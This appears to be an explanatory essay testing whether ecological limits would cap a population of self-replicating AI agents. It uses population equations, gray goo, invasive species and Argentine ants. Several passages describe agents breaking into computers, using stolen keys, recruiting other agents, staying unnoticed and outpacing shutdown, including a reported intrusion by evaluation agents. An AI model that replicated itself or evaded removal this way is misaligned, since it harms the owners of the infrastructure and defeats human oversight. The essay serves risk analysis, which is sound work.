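# Do ecological limits on living replicators also limit self-copying AI agents?

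## The argument for a natural ceiling, and the population arithmetic behind it

A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, such as a bacterium, an ant colony, a computer virus or, possibly, an AI agent. Ecologists have never found a living replicator without limits. Populations run short of food, lose nesting sites to rivals, and attract predators and diseases. The ceiling, or carrying capacity (K), is the population size at which additions no longer exceed losses under given conditions.

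Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ecology of AI Risk*, derived three risk indicators from population and ecosystem models. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, wrote a growth equation for agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. They worry that such a population could expand faster than anyone can shut it down.

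One reply to that worry is that living things have copied themselves for billions of years and have always run into limits, so self-copying software should run into them too, early enough to prevent a catastrophe. Whether that follows depends on what an AI copy needs to run and on the arithmetic of population growth.

### What an AI agent copies

The models behind today's chatbots and agents are large files of numbers, called weights, which developers adjust during training until the model produces useful output. Running a trained model is called inference, and it requires memory to hold the weights and processors to do the arithmetic. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post about self-replicating AI, estimates that this hardware costs about a million dollars for the most capable models.

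Many companies keep their best weights private and rent out access. A customer's program sends text over the internet, along with a secret key that identifies the account, and receives the model's output. Other developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run these open-weight models. An agent is a model together with a program that lets it run commands, browse the web, send messages and keep notes over many steps.

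Three different things can therefore multiply:

- A model's weights. The agent puts the file on another machine and starts inference there. A model of 500 billion numbers at two bytes each fills about a terabyte, and the new machine needs memory to match. An agent built on an open-weight model can simply download the file again.
- An agent running on a rented model. Only the surrounding program moves, and it fits on a cheap server. The weights stay with the provider, so the new agent needs money or a stolen key, and a provider that does not cut it off.
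- A set of instructions and memories. The text files that give an agent its goals, habits and history can take up less than a megabyte. Another agent that is already running may take them on.

Crawley and Tanaka count a new member of the population only when an active system can itself help to add more. Weights on a disk do not count, so counting files would badly overstate the population. A newly acquired server with nothing running on it does not count either, and a controller with several subagents counts once if they act as a single system. Agents that were already running count when other agents recruit them. Crawley and Tanaka's example is a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Below, a "copy" means one running agent that can help add further agents.

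### The argument in four steps

The case for a natural ceiling seems to have no canonical statement. It circulates mostly as a remark, and parts of it turn up in texts written for other purposes. Set out in order, it runs like this:

1. All known replicators meet limits on their numbers.
2. Those limits come from scarce resources, from competitors and from enemies such as predators and disease.
3. Copies of an AI agent also need scarce resources, including chips, electricity, money and access to computers, and they too will meet competitors and enemies.
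4. Limits will therefore cap a population of AI copies before it can do catastrophic harm.

Grace (2022) makes a similar argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence. Grace observes that species of every level of intelligence live side by side, and that elephants have not "won over gnats" or gained obviously more control of the environment. Grace also finds it unlikely at first sight that an AI would rapidly destroy the world, because no other entity has ever done so. These points concern intelligence and power rather than copying, and Grace still concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern. Elephants and gnats also compete for very little, so their coexistence is weak evidence about two populations that need the same things.

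A much older version of the argument rests on dependence. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because they could not exist without them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model around that conjecture. Copies that share weights and infrastructure can all fail together, and in the model humans then restore some of them. If the AI systems cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population reduces AI growth, and under the model's assumptions AI cannot drive human numbers to zero. A parasite that harms its host faces roughly the same limit. In the same model, however, once AI systems can recover and expand without human help, human decline can become self-reinforcing and end in human extinction.

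Other writers accept most of the premises and draw the opposite conclusion. *The Next Ecology* predicts that selection among self-copying models will produce abilities that no laboratory has seen, and treats the cost of hardware as a barrier that will probably fall, perhaps by the end of 2027. A commenter on the post expects artificial species to compete "with us and each other for energy and compute". The competition in the second premise sounds less reassuring when humans are among the competitors.

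The argument is weakest between the third step and the fourth. The first three steps support the claim that a ceiling exists, but the conclusion is about how high that ceiling is relative to the number of copies that could cause a catastrophe, and the premises include neither number.

### Exponential and logistic growth

When nothing is scarce, a population grows in proportion to its size:

dN/dt = rN

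Here N is the number of members, t is time, and r is the growth rate, meaning additions minus losses per member per unit of time while the population is small. Such a population doubles about every 0.69/r units of time. The simplest model in Crawley and Tanaka has this form. During each time interval, every agent tries to add others, some attempts succeed, and a fixed fraction of the existing agents disappears through shutdown, detection or lack of funds. Crawley and Tanaka assume that resources never run short, so this model has no ceiling. They acknowledge the assumption and say that under scarcity the number of agents each success adds would have to depend on population size.

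The usual way to put a ceiling in is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The bracket is the unused share of the ceiling, K. When a population is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. At half of K, growth per member has fallen by half, but the population as a whole adds the most members per day. Growth stops at K. *From Cooperation to Hierarchy* (2026), a simulation study, applies the same bracket to artificial agents, multiplying their birth rate by 1 − N/K, and treats this as standard. The formula is a simplification, because real populations can overshoot and crash, K can change from year to year, and growth per member sometimes rises at first as numbers increase (the Allee effect).

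Suppose 10 copies of an AI agent start to spread and their number doubles every 3 days, which makes r about 0.23 per day. The table shows the number of copies with no ceiling, a ceiling of one million, and a ceiling of ten million.

| Day | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1 million | Ceiling of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 320 | 320 | 320 |
| 30 | 10,200 | 10,100 | 10,200 |
| 40 | 103,000 | 94,000 | 102,000 |
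| 50 | 1.04 million | 510,000 | 942,000 |
| 60 | 10.5 million | 913,000 | 5.1 million |
| 70 | 106 million | 991,000 | 9.1 million |

The population reaches half of the one-million ceiling after about 50 days. Raising the ceiling tenfold moves the halfway point to about day 60, because a tenfold increase takes only 3.3 doublings, or 10 days at 3 days each, whatever the starting size. Raising the ceiling a hundredfold would add 20 days.

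For most of this history the ceiling has almost no effect on growth. On day 30 there are about 10,000 copies, roughly the number of agents that OpenAI ran at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026, according to Lo and Zhao. By then the one-million ceiling has slowed growth by about 1%. If 5,000 copies were enough for a serious attack, there would be enough by day 27, and no ceiling in the table would have noticeably delayed that.

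### Removal and the reproduction number

Removal works differently. The removal rate is the share of a population lost per unit of time to death, patching, shutdown or lack of money. Epidemiologists combine it with the rate of addition in the reproduction number, the average number of new members that each member produces before it is lost:

R = b/m

In this formula, b is the number of new copies per existing copy per day, and m is the removal rate per day. The population grows only if R is above 1. Crawley and Tanaka derive the same condition, in other symbols, for agents working separately. In their version, the success rate of attempts to add agents must exceed the fraction of agents lost per interval divided by the number of agents each success adds.

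The ten copies above had no losses. Suppose they keep adding new copies at the same rate while defenders shut them down at a rate of 10% a day. R is then about 2.3. The population still grows, but it doubles every 5.3 days, and if scarcity slows additions without affecting losses, it levels off at 57% of the old ceiling. At a removal rate of 24% a day, R drops just below 1 and the ten copies dwindle, no matter how many computers are idle. Cutting the ceiling from ten million to one million barely changes the first month of growth, while a removal rate somewhat above the rate of addition ends the outbreak.

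A population with R above 1 can still die out by chance while it is small. In the simplest random version of this model, a line that begins with one copy dies out with probability 1/R, or 43% of the time when R is 2.3. If the population begins with ten independent copies at the same R, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 1 in 4,000.

This matters for the analogy with nature because predators and other enemies remove organisms in the course of feeding themselves. Most software removal requires somebody to notice the need for it, pay for it and carry it out.

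### Competition between two populations

The logistic equation describes one population alone. In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra extended it to two populations that use some of the same resources. For the newcomer, population 1, the equation is:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + αN₂)/K₁)

α measures how much of the newcomers' room one resident takes up. If α is 0.5, two residents take up as much of that room as one additional newcomer does. The residents have a matching equation, with their own ceiling K₂ and a number β for the room each newcomer takes from them.

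Two comparisons determine most outcomes. A few newcomers can increase among a full population of residents only if αK₂ is smaller than K₁. A few residents can recover among a full population of newcomers only if βK₁ is smaller than K₂. Suppose an area could support 1,000 of either population alone, with α at 0.5 and β at 1.2. A full population of residents takes up the equivalent of only 500 of the newcomers' 1,000 places, so the newcomers increase. A full population of newcomers takes up the equivalent of 1,200 places, more than the residents' 1,000, so the residents die out, even though the newcomers never exceed their own ceiling.

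### An earlier use of the reasoning: self-copying nanomachines

The idea that physical limits would restrain an artificial replicator is older than the debate about AI agents. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that microscopic self-copying machines might consume the living world within days, a scenario known as gray goo. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how fast this ecophagy, or eating of the ecosystem, could happen. Finney (2000), in a mailing-list post titled *Freitas on Gray Goo*, had several concerns about the paper but welcomed hard numbers in a debate that had mostly been general.

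The calculation first assumes that nothing limits growth. The smallest plausible machine has about 70 million atoms and might copy itself in around 100 seconds. Life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and contains enough carbon to make 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. Starting from a single machine, the population would reach that mass in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Freitas then considers what could slow the machines. Drifting at 10 metres per second, they would need about 30 days to cover the globe from a single release point, but only 40 minutes from a million release points. Scarce chemical elements could also slow copying, and a shortage of sulfur could make it up to 41 times slower. Plant regrowth could offset only a slow attack, consuming between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year.

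Heat is the strictest limit. Building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules, and the heat from too many machines working at once would destroy their food supply. If the planet's average temperature is to stay at or below 27°C, exponential growth must end when the machines' total mass reaches about 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001% of all living matter. After that, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings take about seven months. An attack slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would take about 20 months.

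The heat limit is severe and takes effect very early. It provides time and a visible signal, but it does not save the biosphere, because the machines still consume it, only more slowly. The limit also depends on an engineering figure that could change. Drexler thought waste heat could in theory be cut a thousandfold, which would allow the final doubling to take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the water in the machines' food. Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this.

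In another of the paper's scenarios, growth reaches a limit too late to help defenders. Solar-powered machines floating in the air would eventually shade one another, which would end their exponential growth. On Freitas's figures, they would dim the sun by 1%, enough for instruments to detect, after 1.85 days and block it completely after 2 days. Defenders would have about three and a half hours between the first warning and complete shading.

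Freitas called for a moratorium on experiments with self-copying hardware, constant infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface and a long research programme on countermeasures, rather than relying on any of these brakes. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, repeat the conclusion that effective countermeasures should be feasible but will take significant effort to develop and deploy. The closest precedent for the ceiling argument therefore relies on defenders to stop the replicators, while physical limits slow the replicators enough for defenders to act.

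### Four things that "limited" can mean

Part of the appeal of the ceiling argument comes from the word "limited", which covers at least four different claims about a newcomer.

- It fails to establish. The newcomer arrives but never forms a population that sustains itself.
- It grows slowly.
- Its numbers stop at a ceiling.
- The residents are safe. Whatever the newcomer's numbers do, those who were there first keep what they need to live.

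Residents are safest when a newcomer fails to establish itself, because a newcomer that dies out cannot displace anyone. But one failure is weak evidence about the next attempt, particularly when attempts take few resources and the agents improve. Ecologists call the residents' power to keep a newcomer down biotic resistance. Enemy release, the advantage a newcomer gains by leaving its enemies behind, has the opposite effect.

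Slow growth helps only if people use the extra time. In the nanomachine calculation, 20 months is a long warning if someone is monitoring the temperature and has a response ready, but otherwise it only delays the harm.

The claim that numbers have a ceiling has the most evidence and the least direct bearing on safety. A ceiling protects people if it is lower than the number of copies that could do grave damage, or if it leaves enough resources for everyone else. In the competition equations, a resident population can die out even though the newcomer never exceeds its own ceiling, and in the 50-day example, the height of the ceiling has little effect in the early weeks. The four-step argument goes from evidence that numbers stop growing at some point to the conclusion that the residents are safe. That conclusion needs a further reason, which has to come from the particular replicator and its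 surroundings.

Four questions bring it out, and they apply to a weed or a computer worm as much as to a population of AI agents:

1. What set the limit: a shortage of resources, competitors, enemies, or people who intervened?
2. How high was it, in numbers or in the share of the available territory?
3. How much damage came before it?
4. What could have moved it, and in particular could planning, coordination or control of infrastructure have done so?

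## Invasive species: what existing ecosystems stop and what they do not

Biologists have recorded thousands of species arriving in places where other species already lived. These records are the largest body of evidence on how well resident species hold back newcomers and what happens to the residents when they fail.

Ecologists divide an invasion into arrival, establishment, spread and impact. A species arrives when people carry it to a new region, in ballast water, garden plants or cages. It has established if it then keeps up its numbers by breeding, without further arrivals. Some established species spread across a continent, while others stay close to the port or garden where they started. Impact is the harm they do to native species, farming or health. Authors differ over whether "invasive" means that a species spreads or that it does damage, which complicates the success rates below.

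Muskrats went through all four stages in Europe. In 1905 five of these North American rodents escaped from a farm near Prague, and within three decades their descendants had invaded the whole continent, according to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, a mathematical study of spreading populations. The ecologist John Skellam later measured the muskrats' range on maps and found that the square root of its area rose in a straight line over the years. The edge of the range was therefore advancing at a constant speed. In the standard theory, that speed is:

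c = 2√(rD)

Here r is the growth rate of a small population and D measures how far individuals move. The formula does not include the ceiling, K. Muskrats behind the front may have reached the limit of what a riverbank can feed, but that limit has no effect at the front, where they are moving into unoccupied land. Muskrats also escaped in Britain, but trappers eliminated them there in the 1930s, as *The eradication of muskrats and coypus from Britain* (Gosling and Baker, 1989) describes.

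### Elton's claim that rich communities resist newcomers

The idea of biotic resistance owes most to the English zoologist Charles Elton. In *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958), he argued that communities with more species are harder to invade because they leave less food and space unused and include more animals and diseases that might attack a newcomer. He noted that pests break out more often in orchards and single-crop fields than in tropical forests, and that newcomers had done particular damage on small islands.

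*Meta-analysis of biotic resistance to exotic plant invasions* (Levine, Adler and Yelenik, 2004) pooled published studies to test whether existing ecosystems resist exotic plants. According to the summary in *The Role of Diversity in Invasive Success or Failure* (Norris-Tull, 2020), 24 of the 52 studies dealt with competition from resident plants, 12 with animals that eat plants or seeds, nine with soil fungi and seven with the diversity of the residents. The analysis looked separately at whether newcomers established and how well individual plants then grew and reproduced.

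Competitors, diversity and plant-eating animals all had large negative effects on both outcomes. Plant-eating animals reduced invasion as effectively as competitors did. In eight of the 27 experiments on these animals, all eight involving mammals, newcomers failed completely to establish or to produce seed. The effects of fungi varied so much that help and harm cancelled out on average.

Even so, Levine and colleagues found little evidence that resident species keep newcomers out, and concluded that residents mostly limit how common an invader becomes. An invader can spread even when residents kill most of its offspring. Suppose each plant of an annual species would leave 20 surviving offspring on bare ground, and residents kill 90% of them. Each plant still leaves two, so the population doubles every year until something else slows it.

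Only one of the diversity studies introduced a plant that was not already present in the habitat, since doing so would usually be unethical. The others used plants that had already overcome whatever resistance the community offers, so we can learn little from them about species that never got in. Resident species may therefore repel more newcomers than the pooled result suggests.

Elton's pattern often reverses outside experimental plots. Levine and D'Antonio (1999), in *Elton revisited*, reviewed the evidence and found that natural communities with more native species often have more invaders too. For example, California's species-rich coast and foothill grasslands contain many more exotic species than the deserts of the western states. Good soil and mild weather probably suit both native and exotic species. Beaury, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Biotic resistance to invasion is ubiquitous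 across ecosystems of the U.S*, examined this conflict between experiments and surveys and found resistance in ecosystems across the country. The two patterns are compatible because a species-rich community can hinder every newcomer and still contain many of them.

### How many introductions succeed

The best-known estimate is the "tens rule", which Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in *The Varying Success of Invaders* (1996). About 10% of introduced species establish themselves, and about 10% of those become pests, so roughly one introduced species in a hundred becomes a pest. Williamson and Fitter used 10% loosely, for anything between 5% and 20%.

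Later counts have mostly been higher. In a global data set, 722 of 1,466 bird introductions (49%) established a population. In *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012) found that 206 of 371 recorded amphibian introductions (56%) had succeeded. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that both mammals and birds do far better than the rule predicts. Some of these figures count introductions and others count species. If a species fails nine times and then establishes, the success rate is 10% if we count introductions and 100% if we count species.

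For plants, *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) re-tested the tens rule's claim that about 10% of established species become invasive, using a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive species. On average, 17% to 25% of established plants become invasive, according to a summary by the Northeast Climate Adaptation Science Center, *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024). The share reaches 33% on tropical islands and falls to 7.2% on some continental mainlands.

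All these rates are subject to survivorship bias, because a few birds that escape and die within a month seldom leave a record. Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012), in *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, compared data sets for the two places and showed that missing failures make both establishment and invasion look more common than they are. (Williamson also proposed the tens rule.) Blackburn, Cassey and Duncan (2020), in *Colonization pressure*, argue that nobody can explain why one region has more alien species than another without knowing how many species people brought to each.

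Because some failed introductions go unrecorded, the true failure rate must be higher than the recorded one, which supports the ceiling argument. The same gap makes any exact rate an unreliable basis for reassurance. *Diversity of introduced terrestrial flatworms in the Iberian Peninsula* notes that some researchers have used the tens rule to play down the danger from exotic species, although most failed introductions are unknown.

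### Why repeated introductions raise the odds

The number of individuals that people release, which ecologists call propagule pressure or introduction effort, is one of the most consistent predictors of establishment. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies of plants and animals and found a positive average effect in every subset they examined. In the 11 experiments that recorded whether each release succeeded, ten times as many founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (95% interval 7 to 18.5). At that rate, if ten founders had a 20% chance of establishing, a hundred would have a chance of roughly 74%.

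The number of founders affected establishment most when it was between 10 and 100. Below that range, a hard winter, a shortage of females or bad luck can wipe out the population, and survivors may struggle to find mates. Cassey and colleagues conclude that managers must limit releases to fewer than 10 individuals to have some confidence of preventing establishment, and that some risk remains even then.

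Repetition helps for a further reason. Several releases in different years and places are unlikely all to meet the same bad winter, and later arrivals can top up a dwindling population. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each invasion attempt has a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. At 1% per attempt, the same 90% chance takes about 230 attempts. Resident species can lower the chance per attempt considerably without changing the eventual result, which is why Levine and colleagues thought resistance was most likely to defeat an invader when few seeds arrive.

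Moulton and Cropper (2019) disputed that releasing more birds makes a species more likely to establish. They argued that early success might encourage people to release more birds, so that large totals would be a result of establishment. They also grouped 832 introductions by size and found no relationship between size and success. Other ecologists reanalysed the same data in *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations* and traced that result to statistical errors. Of the 227 smallest introductions, 64 (28%) succeeded, and the odds of success rose with the number of birds. After allowing for differences between bird families and locations, the fitted slope implies that a tenfold increase in birds multiplied the odds by about 2.6. That is well below the figure from the experiments. The ecologists also recognised that many releases failed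 because the place was unsuitable, and more birds would not have helped. The experimental results cannot be explained by early success encouraging further releases, because the experimenters set the numbers in advance.

### Newcomers that leave their enemies behind

A species that arrives in a new region meets new enemies but also escapes old ones. The few founders may happen to carry no parasites. *Parasites, pathogens, and invasions by plants and animals* (Torchin and Mitchell, 2004) explains that even if the founders do carry parasites, those that need a dense host population die out while the newcomers are scarce. Other parasites need a second host species that does not live in the new region.

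Introduced species leave many of their parasites and diseases behind. *Release of invasive plants from fungal and viral pathogens* (Mitchell and Power, 2003) compared the diseases of 473 European plant species at home and in the United States, where they had established. On average, 84% fewer kinds of fungus and 24% fewer kinds of virus infected each species in the United States. *Introduced species and their missing parasites* (Torchin, Lafferty and colleagues, 2003) compared native and introduced populations of 26 species of molluscs, crustaceans, fish, birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles. The introduced populations had half as many parasite species, and a smaller share of their members carried infections.

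It is less certain whether this release explains invasions. Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues, in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?* (2004), argue that every introduced species loses enemies, including the many that remain rare and harmless. This loss alone therefore cannot explain why a few become pests. The counts may also exaggerate the release, because the founders usually come from one part of the native range and never carried every parasite recorded across that range.

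Mitchell and Power offer a partial answer, since plants that had escaped more of their diseases were listed as harmful by more American states and organisations. That is a correlation, and it doesn't show which enemies mattered. Resident enemies matter too. The pooled experiments found that native animals suppress exotic plants about as much as competing plants do, whereas the strongest version of enemy release predicts that native animals should largely leave exotic plants alone. *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining* (Jeschke and colleagues, 2012) compared six leading explanations across the literature and found better support for enemy release than for biotic resistance or the tens rule, although support for all six had weakened over time.

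An invader's release from its enemies also wears off, but for an annual weed this takes hundreds of generations. In *Controls on pathogen species richness in plants' introduced and native ranges*, Mitchell, Blumenthal and colleagues studied 124 plant species from Europe that now grow in North America. Those that arrived 400 years ago had six times as many pathogens as those that arrived 40 years ago.

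### A fungus that ran short of hosts and still caused extinctions

The amphibian chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, lives on the skin of frogs, toads and salamanders. Amphibians take in water and salts through their skin, so a heavy infection upsets the blood's salt balance until the heart stops. The fungus probably came from Asia, and the trade in live amphibians helped spread it around the world.

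*Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (Scheele and colleagues, 2019) attributed declines in at least 501 amphibian species to a fungal disease, including 90 presumed extinctions. It found that the declines had peaked in the 1980s, more than a decade before scientists identified the fungus. Only 12% of the affected species showed signs of recovery, while 39% were still declining. Lambert and colleagues (2020) replied in *Science* that the data and methods behind the figure of 501 were deficient, and that the number of affected species remained unknown. Scheele's group stood by the count, but neither side doubted that the disease had devastated many species.

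The fungus needs amphibian skin, so the supply of hosts limits its growth. In the simplest models of disease, infected animals meet fewer healthy ones as hosts die, so the reproduction number falls below 1 and the disease fades out while some hosts are still alive.

That protection fails when the fungus can live on something else. Some amphibian species, including the American bullfrog, often carry the infection without falling ill. Tadpoles of vulnerable species can also survive with it, since the fungus grows mainly on their mouthparts. Its spores swim through water, so a rare frog that shares a stream with tolerant species keeps catching the disease even when few of its own kind remain. The limit on the fungus depends on all its hosts together, so losing one species barely changes that limit.

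Chytrid is relevant to the dependence argument, which holds that a replicator cannot survive if it destroys what it lives on. The fungus has no foresight and gained nothing from killing off its hosts, but losing them did not stop it.

### Boom and bust

Some invaders become extremely common and then collapse. Canadian waterweed clogged British canals and rivers in the nineteenth century and later declined in many of them, though nobody has established why. If most invasions went this way, resident species might only need to outlast the invader.

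Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017) found in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions* that people had cited population collapses, or busts, as a reason to leave troublesome invaders alone, although few studies had defined a bust or tested for one properly. A common method measures the fall from the highest recorded population to the lowest one after it. Every fluctuating population has a highest year, and some later year must be lower, so the method finds busts even in populations that are varying around a steady average. In tests on simulated data, it greatly exaggerated how often busts happen and how deep they are.

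There is no trustworthy figure for the share of invasions that end in a bust. In *Now you see them, now you don't!*, Simberloff and Gibbons (2004) searched for documented crashes of established invaders and found that they do occur, but too rarely to justify doing nothing. A bust may also come too late for native species, because a snail that dies out during the boom does not return when the invader declines.

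### Mirror bacteria: a newcomer with almost no enemies

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including Adamala and Agashe, warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* about mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The group thought building one would take at least another decade.

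The natural enemies of bacteria rely on their prey's molecules having the usual handedness. A virus that attacks bacteria needs the host cell to read its genes, which a mirror cell could not do. Microscopic predators might swallow mirror bacteria but would have trouble digesting them. Human, animal and plant immune systems would miss many of the signs they use to detect bacteria, and the human body would struggle to cut up mirror proteins, which it must do to mount a full antibody response. The group considered it plausible that mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in many species and persist in the wild, and recommended that nobody create them without compelling evidence that they would be safe.

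The main ecological objection is that mirror bacteria could not use much of the world's food, including ordinary glucose, because it has the wrong handedness, so they would probably grow more slowly than their rivals. The group answered that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that a mirror version of a photosynthetic bacterium could make its own food from light and carbon dioxide. Slow growth is also no barrier if the death rate is lower by a larger factor. In the formula R = b/m, a bacterium that divides at a fifth of its rivals' rate but dies at a tenth of theirs has twice their reproduction number.

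In *Mirror of the unknown* (2025), Ting Zhu, a biologist who builds mirror-image molecules, replied to the warning. Zhu argued that complete mirror bacteria remain a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could block useful research on mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. This reply mainly concerns timing and regulation. Settling the dispute about food and enemies by direct experiment would require making the organism, so the case still rests on known mechanisms and is much weaker evidence than a recorded invasion.

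### What carries over to AI agents

The high failure rate of introductions is the best evidence from invasions for the ceiling argument. Half of the recorded bird introductions failed, and counting unrecorded failures would raise that share. Introduced species fail because too few arrive or because the place does not suit them, and an AI agent could fail in the same ways. It might land on a server with too little memory, or lose its only stolen key before it has added a second copy of itself.

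That rate describes single attempts by organisms that did not choose where they landed. A person who releases agents can start with a thousand of them, pick suitable machines and change the program after each failure. A capable agent might do the same for its own copies. Such attempts would not be independent, and the chance of success, p, could rise from one to the next. The acclimatisation societies that settled European birds in New Zealand in the nineteenth century had some of these advantages, since their members chose the species and could release more birds after a failure.

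Resistance may also be weaker for software, since its removal depends mostly on people, as it did with the British muskrats.

The ceiling on an invader's numbers gives resident species little protection. The chytrid fungus ran short of hosts in one stream after another, but dozens of species probably disappeared anyway because the fungus did not depend on any one of them. For AI copies, the matching question is whether they need the particular people, companies or machines they damage. A copy that depends on a single provider would have nowhere to run if it ruined that provider, but a population spread over many providers could ruin several and continue.

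Early records of self-copying agents will probably have the same gap as the bird records, because failed attempts may go unreported. Successful agents may also be missing because, unlike starlings, they have a reason to stay unnoticed.

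## Argentine ants: an invader whose colonies do not fight each other

The Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*, is a brown ant about two millimetres long from the Paraná River basin in South America. Trade carried it overseas in the nineteenth century, and it now lives in 36 countries, according to *Potential Distribution of Linepithema humile* (2026). In most places it has invaded, its nests form supercolonies, in which workers and queens can move between nests without a fight. These networks are so large that ants at opposite ends never meet. Supercolonies are the closest biological case to a population of cooperating AI copies, and they help to show how much of the limit on a population's size comes from conflict among its own members.

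### What fighting does to numbers

Suarez, Tsutsui and colleagues (1999), in *Behavioral and genetic differentiation between native and introduced populations*, put one worker from each of two nests into a vial and watched for five minutes, repeating the test five to ten times per pair of nests. Around Buenos Aires, in the native range, workers from 9 of 12 pairs of nests fought. In California, workers from only 1 of 15 pairs fought, and in Chile none of the 7 pairs did, although the distances between nests were similar.

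The ants are also far less dominant in their native range. At two reserves in and near Buenos Aires, they lived in communities of 27 and 32 ant species and took over only 4 of 30 tuna baits. At the edge of invaded areas in California, they shut native ants out of 76% of baits on average. Suarez and colleagues also cite counts from California in which Argentine ants were four to ten times as dense as all native ants combined on comparable uninvaded land.

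Fighting limits density because nests fight more often as they crowd together. Fights kill workers, and workers that guard a border do not collect food. When Holway and colleagues kept pairs of Argentine ant colonies side by side in the laboratory, the pairs that did not fight ended up with more workers. *Colony-structure variation and interspecific competitive ability in the invasive Argentine ant* describes a further experiment in which colonies of a native ant did worse next to a peaceful pair than next to a hostile one.

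The logistic equation can show this if we split the effect of crowding in two:

dN/dt = rN − (s + f)N², which gives K = r/(s + f)

Here s is the drag on growth from shared food and nest sites, and f is the drag from fights between colonies. If fighting makes up three quarters of the total drag, ending it raises the population ceiling fourfold. A ceiling remains because the ants still share limited food and nest sites. The growth rate r stays the same, so a small, isolated population grows no faster at first.

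A higher population limit for one species can still wipe out others. Suppose an area could support 1,000 residents, or 1,000 newcomers whose colonies fight, and each newcomer takes up half a resident's place. 1,000 newcomers then fill 500 of the residents' 1,000 places, and the residents persist. If the colonies stop fighting and the newcomers can reach 4,000, they fill 2,000 places and the residents die out, even though each newcomer competes no better than before. Suarez and colleagues likewise attribute the Argentine ant's strength to its large number of workers, since individual workers are not especially good competitors.

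### Why the neighbours stopped fighting

Ants recognise members of their colony by chemical cues that are at least partly inherited. In 2000 Neil Tsutsui and colleagues compared the DNA of ants from Argentina with that of ants from a supercolony stretching from San Diego to Ukiah, north of San Francisco. *Success of Introduced Argentine Ants Tied to Reduced Genetic Variation* (McDonald, 2000) reports that the native ants were about twice as genetically diverse. Tsutsui attributed this to a genetic bottleneck, in which a few founders brought only a few versions of the recognition genes, so all their descendants accept each other as nestmates.

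Results from Europe fit this poorly. For *Evolution of supercolonies*, Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002) collected ants at 33 sites along 6,000 kilometres of coast from Italy to Atlantic Spain and tested whether workers from each pair of sites would fight. Thirty sites belonged to one supercolony and three, in eastern Spain, to another. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, however far apart their nests were. When workers from different supercolonies met, at least one died in 235 of 241 trials. The pattern held after 18 months in the laboratory, when all the workers had been raised there, so the recognition cues must be largely genetic.

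Yet the European ants had lost only 28% of the gene variants found in a native population, and simulations suggested that at least 6 to 13 mated queens had founded the European population. Giraud and colleagues thought this bottleneck was too mild to have erased the recognition cues, and proposed that natural selection had erased them. In their account, nests became crowded in the new range because the ants had fewer enemies there. Colonies with a rare scent fought most of their neighbours, while those with the common scent fought few and raised more young, so the rare scents disappeared.

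Both explanations assume that the ants changed after they left South America. Pedersen, Krieger and colleagues (2006), in *Native supercolonies of unrelated individuals in the invasive Argentine ant*, found that native ants also live in supercolonies, mostly 25 to 500 metres across. In both ranges, nestmates were no more closely related than random members of their supercolony. Ants that share a scent therefore treat each other as kin and do not fight, even though they are not close kin. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the main difference between the ranges is the size of the supercolonies, which they attributed to ecological conditions in the new range.

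Most ants in a very large Argentine ant supercolony never meet an enemy of their own species, because few of them live near its border. The length of border per hectare is inversely proportional to a territory's width, so a supercolony 100 kilometres across has about one five-hundredth as much border per hectare as one 200 metres across.

It is harder to say how much the lack of fighting between colonies contributes to the ants' success. They also left enemies behind, including parasitic flies that make them abandon food during the day in Brazil. In Japan, four lineages have formed supercolonies but only one has been very successful, and *Intraspecific differences in the invasion success of the Argentine ant Linepithema humile* (Seko, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) links the difference to breadth of diet. *The diminutive supercolony* found strong fighting between colonies in the south-eastern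 United States and twice as many gene variants as in California. Fire ants also hold Argentine ants back in the south-east, so it is difficult to isolate the effect of fighting by comparing the two regions. The clearest evidence that a lack of fighting raises ant numbers comes from the laboratory experiments, which used small captive colonies.

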